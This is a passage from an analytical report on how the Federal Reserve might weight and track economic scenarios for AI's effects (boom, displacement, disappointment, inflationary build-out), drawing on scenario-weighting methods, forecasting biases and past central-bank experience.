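A committee can also guard against a wrong model by following a simple rule that does tolerably well in many models, even if it is best in none. Garga and colleagues compared a Taylor-type rule that moves the rate gradually with one that moves it at once. In their baseline scenario, the gradual rule kept unemployment closer to its long-run level. In their recession scenario, the immediate rule did better because it cut faster. A committee sure there would be no crash could safely choose the gradual rule, but it would also have little need for a robust one.

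Some rules avoid r* and u* altogether, which is attractive when AI may be changing both. One version is

rate = last quarter's rate + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − rise in unemployment over the past year

With this rule, the committee doesn't need to know whether 4.2% or 4.7% unemployment counts as full employment, only whether unemployment is rising. But leaving u* out of the formula assumes that it hasn't changed much over the year, and that assumption fails in the displacement scenario. If unemployment rose by half a point in a year because office workers needed retraining, the rule would cut the interest rate by half a point in that quarter, just as it would if customers had stopped spending.

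### Weighting scenarios to match a forecast

The Tealbook's forecast ranges come with probabilities, but its scenarios don't. In September 2026 the Fed published a paper by Adrian, Giannone and colleagues on connecting the two, in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*. Its method, Scenario Synthesis, first appeared in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025).

Adrian and colleagues first turn each scenario from a single path into a range of outcomes. The Fed usually publishes only the path, so they take the range around the baseline and shift it to centre on the scenario's figure. They then choose a reference, a separate estimate of how likely different growth rates are, which can come from a survey, a statistical model or staff judgment. Finally, they use a computer to find the mix of baseline and scenarios closest to the reference, with no scenario given more weight than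 the baseline.

They tried this on the staff's scenarios from December 2007, the month the Great Recession began, using two forecasts from the time as references. The New York Fed staff's forecast, after some conversion, implied a 25% chance that output would shrink over 2008, while private forecasters put the chance at 7%.

| Weights for December 2007 | New York Fed as reference | Private forecasters as reference |
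|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| Credit crunch | 23.8% | 1.3% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| More room to grow | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| Three other scenarios together | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Overlap between best mix and reference | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Both columns use the same scenarios, but the credit crunch gets almost a quarter of the weight in one and almost none in the other. The method converts someone else's view of the risks into weights and does not itself estimate how likely a crunch is, so it can only be as good as that view.

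The repeated figures show that the cap on weights affected the results. The credit crunch might have received a weight above 23.8% if the method had allowed it to outweigh the baseline. When the private forecasters were the reference, "More room to grow" alone overlapped by 83.2%, more than the best permitted mix. Adrian and colleagues impose the cap because the baseline is the staff's central projection, but when the baseline is badly wrong, the cap hides part of the error.

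The overlap figures may be more useful than the weights. Someone running the method in December 2007 would have learned from them that the staff's scenarios were too mild, since even the best mix could not reproduce the New York Fed's view. A separate scenario for a larger fall in house prices got only about 1% of the weight because its growth figure was so close to the baseline that it added little.

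The scenarios matched the reference much better in December 2018, a calmer period. With a New York Fed statistical model as the reference, the best mix of scenarios overlapped with it by 96%. The baseline got about 48% of the weight, a stronger economy 15%, two mild slowdowns 30% together, and a financial recession 7%. With the Board's statistical reference, the baseline got 87%. When Adrian and colleagues matched inflation as well as growth, the weight on a foreign slowdown rose from 17% to 38%, because the reference included a good chance of low inflation and this was one of the few scenarios with low inflation.

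Adrian and colleagues say these weights usually aren't probabilities. They match probabilities only if one model produced all the scenarios and the reference, and if the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. The AI scenarios would fail this test. Warsh said that many other outcomes were possible, and the staff would probably need different models for a research boom and a credit crisis.

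For AI, the method would be most useful for finding missing scenarios. In the worked example, inflation is at or below 2% in all three of Warsh's scenarios. If the reference included a substantial chance of inflation above 3%, no mix of the three would match it, and the staff would see that they needed something like the build-out scenario. Finding a reference would be hard, because a statistical model fitted to past data has the same limitation with AI as the ranges in the Tealbook.

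Stating weights could also help members see why they disagree, which they can't tell from their preferred rates alone. One member may think a crash is more likely than the others do. Moving ten points of probability from the boom to disappointment lowers the weighted rate in the example to 3.39%. A second member may accept the original weights but expect the crash to come with 3% inflation, which gives about 4.1%. A third may agree with both the weights and the forecasts but care more about the unemployment a crash would cause, and prefer 3.32%. More data on share prices might settle the first disagreement, and a better model of inflation might settle the second, but neither would settle the third.

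Adrian and colleagues present the method as a way to assess risk, "not a decision rule". They also warn against setting policy by averaging the paths that suit each scenario, because the committee's beliefs, its decisions and the state of the economy all affect one another. The warning also applies to the 3.79%, which is the best rate for a one-off decision, because the committee decides again every six or seven weeks.

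### Where the probabilities could come from

Starting around 2000, New York Fed staff used judgment to assign probabilities to their scenarios, then combined them into a full range of outcomes. Private forecasting firms often publish explicit probabilities because their clients want a single risk-adjusted number, but FOMC members have to supply their own.

A committee that sets a rate without stating probabilities still acts as if it had assigned them. If it considered only the boom and disappointment and aimed for 3.875%, the middle of today's range, it would be acting as if the crash had an 8% chance. Members might never have thought of that number, but it would be easier to challenge if they had stated it.

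Expert surveys are an obvious source of better numbers. The most detailed so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026). It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

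The survey also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and could outperform people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), growth in 2050 would be 3.5% a year, compared with 2.4% in 2025. Only 55% of adults would be working or looking for work, which the summary equates to about 10 million fewer jobs, and the richest tenth would own 80% of all wealth. The summary attributes only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts to disagreement about how capable AI will be, so the FOMC would still be uncertain about growth even if it could forecast AI progress confidently.

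The Fed can't take its scenario probabilities directly from this survey. The economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, but that doesn't establish how likely each of Warsh's scenarios is. Rapid progress could produce a boom, mass displacement, or, if competition made AI too cheap to be profitable, a crash. The survey also closed about nine months before Warsh's speech, which is a long time in this field. The Fed's own survey of market contacts can't fill the gap, because it counts how many people named a risk, not how likely they thought it was.

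A survey could still serve as a reference for Scenario Synthesis. Economists at the Banque de France have used the method with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For AI, the Fed would have to ask about growth, unemployment and inflation together. Growth is above average in both the boom and displacement scenarios, so a survey of growth alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

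### When imagining a scenario makes it seem likelier

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing how well experts predict political and economic events. In the basic procedure, as Collins describes it in *Expert Political Judgment*, experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, and the ratings were supposed to add up to 10. The outcomes might be GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Open-minded experts, who saw several sides of a question and revised their opinions, did better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

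Tetlock then tested whether imagining scenarios would improve experts' judgment. In one experiment, specialists on Canada considered detailed ways in which Quebec might leave the country or stay. Each possibility seemed more plausible as they considered it, and many raised its probability without lowering the others. Their probabilities added up to more than 100%, even though only one of the outcomes could happen. Open-minded experts were more susceptible to this error, and CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book lists it as the danger of open-mindedness. This is awkward for the Fed, which would want open-minded people to write its scenarios.

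Psychologists call the mechanism unpacking. Someone who puts the chance of an AI crash at 15% may, when asked about each cause separately, give 8% to too many data centres, 7% to cheap rival models, 7% to defaults and 5% to power shortages. These add up to 27%, although the person has learned nothing. Naming each cause brings more reasons to mind than the word "crash" does alone.

Suppose a Fed economist starts with the weights of 40, 20, 15 and 25%, spends a month on the scenarios, and then revises the weights to 50, 35, 35 and 40%. The total is now 160%. Dividing each weight by 1.6 brings the total back to 100% but doesn't remove the distortion. The disappointment scenario now has a weight of 22% instead of 15%, and the weighted rate has fallen from 3.79% to 3.49%.

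Correcting the totals can still help a lot when many people take part. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* tested whether a standard technique for comparing rival hypotheses made analysts more accurate. It did not, and analysts were prone to unpacking whether or not they used it. But when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. The FOMC has up to 19 participants, and the staff could adjust and average their answers in the same way.

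Training may help too. In later forecasting tournaments, some participants learned to develop scenarios, including the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, while others trained in probability. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, notes that the training took less than an hour a year and calls it a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions.

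More fundamentally, supporters of scenarios reply that nobody should read probabilities into them. Adrian and colleagues describe scenarios as "if–then" explorations that do not compete as forecasts. Their purpose is to make people consider possibilities they would otherwise ignore. A planner who had given no thought to a pandemic before 2020 would have been better off overestimating its probability for a while.

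This defence of scenarios works well for a company deciding what to prepare for, since it can prepare for several things at once. It works less well for the FOMC, whose members read about a boom and a crash and then have to vote for one rate. They weigh the two scenarios even if nobody asks them to, and they may give the more vivid one more weight than it deserves.

The committee could reduce the problem by having members estimate probabilities before they see the scenarios. The staff could ask them for the chance that unemployment in two years will be below 4%, between 4% and 5%, between 5% and 6%, or above 6%, with similar questions about inflation. These ranges cover every outcome without overlapping, including outcomes no scenario describes. In 2017 the New York Fed ran an internal survey of this kind with about 13 of its economists. Members could answer again after discussing the scenarios,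 and anyone who had doubled their estimate of the chance of unemployment above 6% would have to point to something they had learned in between.

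## Telling which scenario is under way

On 4 December 2026 the Labor Department reported that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Weinberg thinks the economy is at or near full employment, so employers can find few people to hire. Long sees few industries hiring and pay falling behind prices.

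Both readings are reasonable. The labour force shrank by a million over the past year, or about 83,000 people a month, so payrolls can fall a little without unemployment rising. But people could find support in this report for whichever economy they already expected, strong or weak.

FOMC members could have the same trouble with AI. A member who expects a shared boom can read weak hiring as a sign of rising efficiency, while one who fears displacement can read it as the start of job losses. Money and Banking therefore recommends that the Fed name in advance the evidence most likely to change the odds of each scenario and check it on a schedule.

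### Readings that separate the scenarios

An indicator is useful only if its readings are more likely in some scenarios than in others. Fast productivity growth is equally likely in the shared boom and in displacement, so the committee can't use it to distinguish them, but it can use unemployment. The table covers Warsh's three scenarios and the inflationary build-out. Each cell gives a reading that would support the scenario, followed by a slash and a reading that would count against it. The thresholds are illustrative and do not come from the Fed.

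| | Latest US reading | Shared boom | Displacement | Disappointment | Inflationary build-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth over a year | 2.1% (third quarter 2026) | 3% or more / below 1.5% | 3% or more / below 1.5% | Below 1.5% / 3% or more | About 2% / 3% or more |
| Unemployment | 4.0% (November 2026) | About 4% / above 5% | Above 5% with fast growth / about 4% | Above 5.5% with falling output / about 4% | About 4% / above 5% |
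| Hourly wages over a year | Up 3.0%, with inflation at 3.7% (November 2026) | Beat inflation / trail it | Rise much less than productivity / keep up with it | Slow down / speed up | Speed up to catch prices / slow down |
| Labour's share of output | 53.0%, a record low (third quarter 2026) | Steady / falls fast | Falls fast / steady | Rises as profits shrink / falls | Falls while prices outrun pay / rises |
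| AI revenue | No official figure | Outgrows spending on AI / stalls | Outgrows spending on AI / stalls | Stalls / outgrows spending on AI | Grows, but less than spending / stalls |
| AI investment | Adding about 1 point to GDP growth (early 2026) | Levels off gently / collapses | Levels off gently / collapses | Falls for two quarters / keeps growing | Outruns suppliers / falls |
| Share prices | S&P 500 at 7,543.60 (mid-November 2026) | Rise with profits / fall 30% | Rise with profits / fall 30% | Fall 30% / reach new highs | No clear reading |
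| Component prices | Record rise in smartphone prices (October 2026) | Ease / keep speeding up | Ease / keep speeding up | Drop sharply / keep rising | Keep rising and spread / ease |

### What the data supported in late 2026

The inflationary build-out fits these readings best. Unemployment of 4.0% counts against both displacement and disappointment, and pay that trails inflation counts against the shared boom. Component prices are still rising quickly. The main evidence against the build-out is wage growth, which Long describes as the lowest in more than five years. If higher costs were spreading through the economy, workers would probably be getting larger raises by now.

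Another measure of pay, hourly compensation, is stronger. It rose by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Compensation includes benefits, bonuses and some stock options, which the monthly wage figure leaves out. Large bonuses at technology companies could therefore raise average compensation while most workers fall behind. The two figures also cover slightly different months. Staff would need to decide which one to use before they see the next release.

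Labour's falling share of income looks like evidence of displacement. The 53.0% figure, for businesses outside farming, is the lowest since the series began in 1947. By a broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income in the same quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 when they made up less than half (Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*). Corporate profits reached a record share.

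But the decline started long before AI. Labour's share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. Inflation can also lower the share without any automation, because the share falls whenever companies' prices rise faster than their labour cost per unit of output. That cost rose by only 2.4% in the year to the third quarter. A record low is therefore consistent with both the build-out and displacement, and staff would need to see rising unemployment too before concluding that AI was displacing workers.

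The productivity figures support Warsh's view that growth has been reasonably strong but is not yet clearly a boom. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. That is about halfway between the 3% of earlier booms and the 1.5% of slow periods. Growth has also slowed, from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, and to 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though many more people were using AI by then.

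AI investment is still strong. Money and Banking calculated that by early 2026 its contribution to growth was just short of the 1999 peak. In May, Fed governor Lisa Cook put companies' announced plans for data centres at roughly $1.5 trillion (Axios, 2026, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*). Companies can cancel plans, though, so orders and construction starts are better indicators.

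Investors have been nervous, but the stock market has not crashed. The S&P 500 closed at 7,543.60 in mid-November (Duprey, 2026, *Kevin Warsh Wants to Know If AI Can Transform the Economy*). A 30% fall from there would take it to about 5,280. Share prices are available every second, but they mainly reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong about AI for years.

AI revenue would show more directly whether the investment is paying off, but no official series exists and companies define it differently. Anthropic, now a public company, will have to report quarterly results, which should help. Staff should still leave out sales from one AI company to another, because circular financing can raise revenue even if nobody outside the industry is paying for AI.

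### Why productivity growth is a late signal

Year-on-year productivity growth has ranged from −2% to 7%, so a lasting change of one percentage point is easy to miss. If random noise typically moves one year's figure by 1.5 points, averaging over *n* years cuts the typical error to 1.5/√*n*. Economists who require a change to be at least twice that error would need nine years of data to confirm a one-point rise in trend growth, but only one year to confirm a three-point rise. The Fed would therefore recognize an extreme AI boom quickly, but could remain unsure about a moderate one for most of a decade.

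Quarterly figures are noisier still. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported annualised productivity growth of 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026, and the third-quarter figure was 3.6%. AI did not change enough in six months to explain the difference.

Statisticians also revise the data. They raised their estimate of productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, and lowered the first-quarter estimate after cutting the GDP growth figure from 2.0% to 1.6% (Quartz, 2026). They first put labour's share for the second quarter at 52.9%, but must have later revised it upwards, because the third quarter's 53.0% was a record low. The November jobs report removed 78,000 jobs from the totals for the previous two months (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*).

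Even accurate productivity figures can mislead, because when orders pick up, companies usually ask their existing staff to do more before they hire. Output per hour then grows faster for a while before slowing again. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours worked at only 0.1%. AI could produce that pattern, but so could employers who can't find workers or don't want to commit to hiring. John Fernald, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, publishes productivity estimates meant to adjust for how hard companies are using their workers and machines. The adjustment helps, but it relies on the past relationship between working hours and effort, which AI might change.

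The timing of the recent pickup in productivity growth is another reason for caution. Batten calculates in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity grew by 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. This acceleration began before the AI investment boom, so the new data centres can't have started it.

Early investment in AI can also lead to the opposite mistake, by making productivity look worse than it is. Suppose a company has 100 employees and sells $20 million of services a year. It moves ten of them off their usual work for a year to reorganise the business around AI, and sales fall to $18 million. Measured output per hour drops by 10%, although the company has built something valuable that the statistics mostly don't count. When the new system starts working, productivity rises quickly and can look better than it is. Erik Brynjolfsson,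 Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve.

In early 2026 Cook said that AI's effect might take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. Weak productivity data in the next few years would therefore be consistent with either a later boom or a disappointment. At eight meetings a year, the FOMC would make 40 to 80 decisions before the effect appeared.

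### John Williams on slow recognition

In his May 2026 speech in Reykjavík, Williams called this delay "the recognition problem". He ran productivity data through a Kalman filter, a standard statistical method that adjusts only slowly to surprises. He compared its estimates with what forecasters believed at the time, using the White House Council of Economic Advisers for the 1970s and a survey of professional forecasters for the past 35 years. The two matched closely. The productivity model he used with the filter is more than 20 years old, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the later forecasts. The experts were slow to recognise changes because there was little in the data to justify moving faster.

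Williams then used the New York Fed's model of the economy to work out why slow recognition matters. In the model, if everyone immediately understands that productivity will grow faster for years, people feel richer, spend more and work a little less. Inflation-adjusted interest rates jump and investment falls sharply. But investment was strong in past productivity booms, and the model fits history much better if people only gradually realise that the gains will last. In that case, consumption and investment both grow faster, and interest rates rise later.

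How quickly people recognize faster productivity growth also affects inflation. The faster growth lowers companies' costs, and if people are slow to notice it, inflation stays lower for a sustained period. If they recognize it immediately, inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Williams concludes that a lasting improvement will probably look like a temporary one in its early stages, although it raises interest rates in the long run.

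Williams chose not to speculate about AI, and his main case fits it only partly. In that case, productivity rises before people notice. With AI, investors have spent heavily on expected gains that the national data don't yet show, so recognition could come years before the gains, or the gains might never come. Williams also described a case in which companies have to buy new equipment to become more productive. Investment then booms and interest rates rise sooner, which looks more like the data-centre boom.

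### The 1970s: overestimating capacity

Productivity growth slowed sharply in the early 1970s, but for years officials continued to overestimate how much the economy could produce. The Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend productivity growth only gradually until 1979, then cut it steeply.

Athanasios Orphanides measured the resulting error by collecting the estimates policymakers had at the time. In early 1975, near the bottom of a recession, those estimates put output roughly 15% below the economy's capacity, while later estimates put it about 5% below. Part of the error came from u*, because the government had treated 4% unemployment as full employment and economists now think the natural rate was about 6%. Overestimates of capacity growth added to the error, since being off by one percentage point a year adds up to about 6% after six years.

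Taylor's original rule gives the output gap a weight of one half, so the ten-point error would have made the suggested interest rate five points too low. Orphanides found that if the Fed had followed the rule using the data available at the time, it would have set rates close to the ones it actually chose.

The Fed cut the federal funds rate from about 13% in July 1974 to just over 5% in the spring of 1975, although annual inflation was above 9%. Inflation fell to about 5% by the end of 1976 but climbed to almost 15% by early 1980, after a second jump in oil prices. To bring it down, the Fed under Paul Volcker let the federal funds rate rise above 19%, and unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982.

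Some dispute that measurement error was the main cause. Taylor argued that by the mid-1970s few serious analysts believed the official estimates of capacity. President Nixon also pressed Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair, to keep monetary policy loose before the 1972 election. Better data might not have helped a central bank that was unwilling to raise unemployment.

The output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below capacity, is still hard to measure in real time. Money and Banking compared first estimates of the gap with current estimates for 111 quarters since 1993. The average revision was 1.2 percentage points, enough to change the interest rate given by Taylor's original rule by 0.6 points. In 21 of those quarters, economists first put output on the wrong side of capacity. Every first estimate from 2002 to 2014 was too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average, so waiting another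 quarter or two would not have corrected the error.

The Fed could repeat the 1970s mistake if AI disappoints. An investment boom can raise measured productivity for a while, and staff might project that the growth will continue. If it stopped, they would overestimate capacity and the FOMC would keep rates too low. If AI does raise trend growth and staff are slow to notice, they would underestimate capacity, and the committee might raise rates to fight inflation that faster supply growth would have prevented anyway.

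### The 1990s: Greenspan's judgment

In September 1996 unemployment was 5.2%, below most estimates of the natural rate, and many Fed officials wanted to raise interest rates before inflation picked up. Official data showed productivity growing by only about 1% a year. Alan Greenspan thought the data were wrong. Companies were investing heavily in computers, and their profits were growing although they had barely raised prices. If their labour costs had been rising as fast as the productivity figures implied, profits should have been shrinking.

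Greenspan asked the Board's staff to break the figures down by industry. Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman found that measured productivity in many service businesses had been falling for years, which was hard to believe because those businesses were buying so much new technology. The statisticians were probably missing some of the businesses' output. Greenspan persuaded the FOMC to leave the federal funds rate at 5.25%.

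Greenspan turned out to be right about productivity. Williams estimates that it grew around 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Unemployment fell to 4.0% by the end of 1999, while inflation excluding food and energy was only about 2%. Greenspan also had some luck, since a strong dollar lowered import prices and health insurance costs were rising unusually slowly.

But he did not keep rates low for the whole boom.

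| | Federal funds rate target | What the FOMC was responding to |
|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | Held at 5.25% | Low unemployment, but little sign of rising inflation |
| March 1997 | Raised to 5.5% | Strong demand |
| September to November 1998 | Cut to 4.75% in three steps | Financial turmoil after Russia's default |
| June 1999 to May 2000 | Raised to 6.5% in six steps | Demand growing faster than supply |
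| January to December 2001 | Cut to 1.75% in 11 steps | Falling investment, a recession and the September attacks |

Greenspan still believed in the productivity boom when he raised rates in 1999 and 2000. He worried that rising share prices had made people feel richer, so they were spending more than even a faster-growing economy could produce. Simulations that the staff prepared for the FOMC's February 2000 meeting support this reasoning. Williams notes that in those simulations, faster productivity growth raised demand more than supply in the near term, and inflation-adjusted interest rates had to rise sooner than they otherwise would have.

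The comparison with AI supports the idea that a central bank can sometimes detect a change before official data show it, but it is weaker support for low interest rates in 2026. In September 1996 inflation was about 3% and fairly stable, so Greenspan could wait without much risk. It is now 3.7% and has been above target for years. The labour force was growing by more than a million people a year in the late 1990s, but it has just shrunk by a million. Tariffs are also raising import prices, which the strong dollar lowered in the 1990s.

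The evidence also differs from what Greenspan saw, which was rising profits that the productivity figures could not explain. Profits are high again, but measured productivity growth is already respectable and pay is rising more slowly than prices, which can explain the profits without unmeasured efficiency gains. AI investment's contribution to growth is close to the 1999 peak, so the later years of the 1990s boom, when Greenspan was raising rates, may be the better guide.

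### Evidence that could come sooner

Greenspan reached his conclusion by looking at industries and companies, and the Fed could do the same with AI. A study by the St. Louis Fed estimated that people used AI for between 1.3% and 5.4% of working hours in late 2024, and experts expect about 18% by 2030. The Census Bureau also asks about AI use every two weeks, in a survey of 1.2 million businesses. These figures show how fast AI is spreading long before it changes national productivity, but they can't distinguish the shared boom from displacement, because workers use AI heavily in both.

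Data on hiring and firing are better for telling which scenario is under way. If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, layoffs would probably rise and people would take longer to find new jobs. In September 2026, employers laid off 1.6 million people, about as many as in August, while 3.4 million workers quit, which people rarely do when they fear unemployment. Employers had 7.5 million vacancies, roughly one for every unemployed person (Times of Oman).

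Layoff data would miss companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, which would hurt young workers first. Money and Banking cites work by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable, and Simon and colleagues found that AI has so far mostly changed what people do within their jobs. Employment can fall among young workers without changing the overall mix much, because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce. For the displacement scenario, the staff should therefore track young people's hiring separately instead of waiting for the national unemployment rate to move.

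The staff could distinguish the shared boom from the inflationary build-out by tracking prices and quantities sold together. If companies buy more computing power while its price falls, supply is growing faster than demand; if the price rises, demand is growing faster. The same test works for electricity, memory chips and electricians' labor, and the Fed could run it every month without knowing u*, r* or the trend in productivity.

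## Deciding what to publish

Each February the Fed publishes numbers for the severe recession in its bank stress test, and few people mistake them for its forecast for the coming year, because they know the test always describes a disaster. The AI scenarios would be easier to misread. They come from staff who advise the FOMC on interest rates, so people might reasonably wonder whether the committee believes one of them.

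### The options

The Fed could keep the AI scenarios internal, describe them in words, publish their numbers, or publish both their numbers and the interest rate it would set in each. The table applies these options to the disappointment scenario from the worked example, which uses invented numbers.

| What the Fed publishes | What investors learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing until the Tealbook comes out about five years later | Investors guess, and a leak helps whoever hears it first |
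| A description in words | Share prices fall and unemployment rises | Readers supply their own numbers, and nobody can check the scenario later |
| Numbers for the economy | Inflation is 1.6% and unemployment 6.2% | Headlines turn the scenario into a forecast |
| Numbers and an interest rate | The Fed would aim for 0.15% | Investors treat the rate as a promise |

Warsh chose to describe the scenarios in words. He said only that unemployment would rise more in the disappointment scenario than in the displacement scenario. That could mean an unemployment rate of 5% or 8%, and a bank estimating its credit card losses would need to know which. But Pringle quotes him as saying that the conference's aim was "a humble one", to ask the right questions, and a description in words is enough for that.

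The third and fourth options are more similar than they look. To calculate the Taylor rule's rate for the displacement scenario, an investor would need the Fed's assumptions about r* and u* as well as inflation and unemployment. If the Fed published all four, anyone could calculate the rate in a minute.

Publishing interest rate forecasts can hurt people who rely on them. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, forecasts its own policy rate and has long described the result as a forecast, not a promise. In February 2022 it expected to first raise the rate in the second half of 2024, but it raised it in April 2022. Many Swedish mortgages have floating rates, so the mistake soon became expensive for households that had relied on the forecast. A scenario at least comes with a stated condition, but headlines tend to leave it out.

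### What the Bank of England did with Bernanke's advice

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. The Bank had badly underestimated inflation, which reached 11.1% in October 2022.

The Bank of England's main forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path investors expected. If that forecast showed inflation falling far below the Bank's 2% target, investors concluded that the Bank thought the path was too high. In November 2022, investors expected the Bank's policy rate to rise from 3% to about 5.25%. The forecast showed inflation far below target, and the governor, Andrew Bailey, said rates would probably have to rise by less than investors expected. The policy rate reached 5.25% the following August.

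In a review the Bank published in April 2024, Bernanke recommended giving this central forecast less prominence and publishing selected scenarios beside it to help people understand which risks the Bank was guarding against. He also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as widening bands of colour. He deferred the question of whether the Bank should publish its own expectations for interest rates.

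The Bank began by describing scenarios in words. In August 2024 Bailey set out three cases for British inflation. The remaining pressure might fade by itself, it might fade only after a period of weak demand, or wage and price setting might have changed for good, in which case rates would have to stay high for longer. Members of the Bank's rate-setting committee then referred to these cases when they explained their votes.

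In May 2025 the Bank added numbers to its scenarios. Alongside its central forecast, it published one scenario with weaker demand and lower inflation, and another with more persistent inflation and an economy able to produce less. On the same day, five members of the committee voted to cut the policy rate by a quarter point to 4.25%, two voted for a half-point cut, and two voted for no change. The scenarios made it easier to see how sensible people could disagree by that much.

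Investors seemed more interested in the vote than in the scenarios. The two votes for no change surprised them, and the pound and British government bond yields rose. Nobody seems to have mistaken either scenario for the Bank's forecast, which is mildly reassuring about the danger of misreading. But the reaction also suggests that investors learned little from the scenarios about the next decision. In November 2025 the Bank began publishing a short statement from each committee member, which gives investors a better idea of who worries about which scenario.

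### Canada without a baseline

The Bank of Canada went further on 16 April 2025, when it replaced its baseline with two scenarios because the outlook depended on US tariffs that President Trump kept changing.

In the first scenario, negotiators removed most of the tariffs, but uncertainty weakened growth in the meantime. Inflation fell to about 1.5% for a year, partly because Canada had scrapped its consumer carbon tax. In the second scenario, a long trade war caused a recession lasting about a year, and inflation rose above 3% in mid-2026.

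The Bank did not attach an interest rate path to either scenario, but it used them to explain its decision that day. After seven cuts in a row, it left its policy rate at 2.75%. Growth was weak in both scenarios, which was a reason to cut, but inflation moved in opposite directions in the two. The governor, Tiff Macklem, said the Bank would look less far ahead than usual until the situation was clearer.

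In July the Bank still had no baseline. It published one scenario with the tariffs then in force, one with higher tariffs and one with lower. It returned to a single forecast at its October 2025 meeting, when it had a better idea of US policy, and cut its rate to 2.25%. Neither of the April scenarios happened as written. The United States kept steep tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars, but the Canadian economy grew again in the third quarter.

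The Bank of Canada managed without a baseline forecast for about six months because its main uncertainty came from one government's decisions, and those became clearer fairly quickly. Uncertainty about AI could last a decade. If the Fed dropped its baseline forecast until that uncertainty was resolved, it might not publish another one for years.

### A "severe" scenario that was too mild

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Central Bank kept its baseline and added an adverse and a severe scenario.

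| Euro area, percent | Baseline | Adverse | Severe | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2022 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | About 3.5 |
| Inflation in 2022 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Inflation in 2023 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Inflation was worse than in the severe scenario, while growth in 2022 was close to the baseline. The staff had assumed that higher inflation would come with much lower growth, which would have been a reason for the ECB to raise rates slowly. With the economy still growing well, the ECB raised rates quickly from July.

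Anyone who took "severe" to mean the worst that could reasonably happen would have been badly prepared. Readers could make the same mistake with Warsh's disappointment scenario, because it is the gloomiest of his three. Even so, the ECB said in its 2025 strategy review that it would take account of risks around the most likely path, partly by using scenarios.

### Bernanke's proposal and Warsh's objections

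In May 2025 Bernanke suggested that the Fed publish a quarterly *Economic Review*. The Fed's staff would provide a full forecast and alternative scenarios, and discuss what the scenarios might mean for interest rates. Bernanke hoped this would teach the public that the Fed's plans depend on what happens to the economy.

The Fed's main forecast publication gives much less detail. At every other meeting, FOMC participants submit projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates, and the Fed shows the interest rates as anonymous dots on a chart. Outsiders can't match a dot to the same person's inflation forecast. If one participant wants a rate of 4.5% and another wants 3.5%, they may expect different economies, or expect the same economy and disagree about what to do. If the Fed published a scenario with a rate attached, outsiders could tell these explanations apart.

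Warsh is moving in the other direction. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that he submitted no interest rate projection at his first meeting as chair in June 2026. He explained his thinking in August at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Forward guidance, which means telling the public where interest rates are likely to go, was essential during the 2008 financial crisis, and he helped to introduce it. But *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026) argues that it has "overstayed its welcome" and that officials who half-commit themselves to future rates find it harder to make the right decision later.

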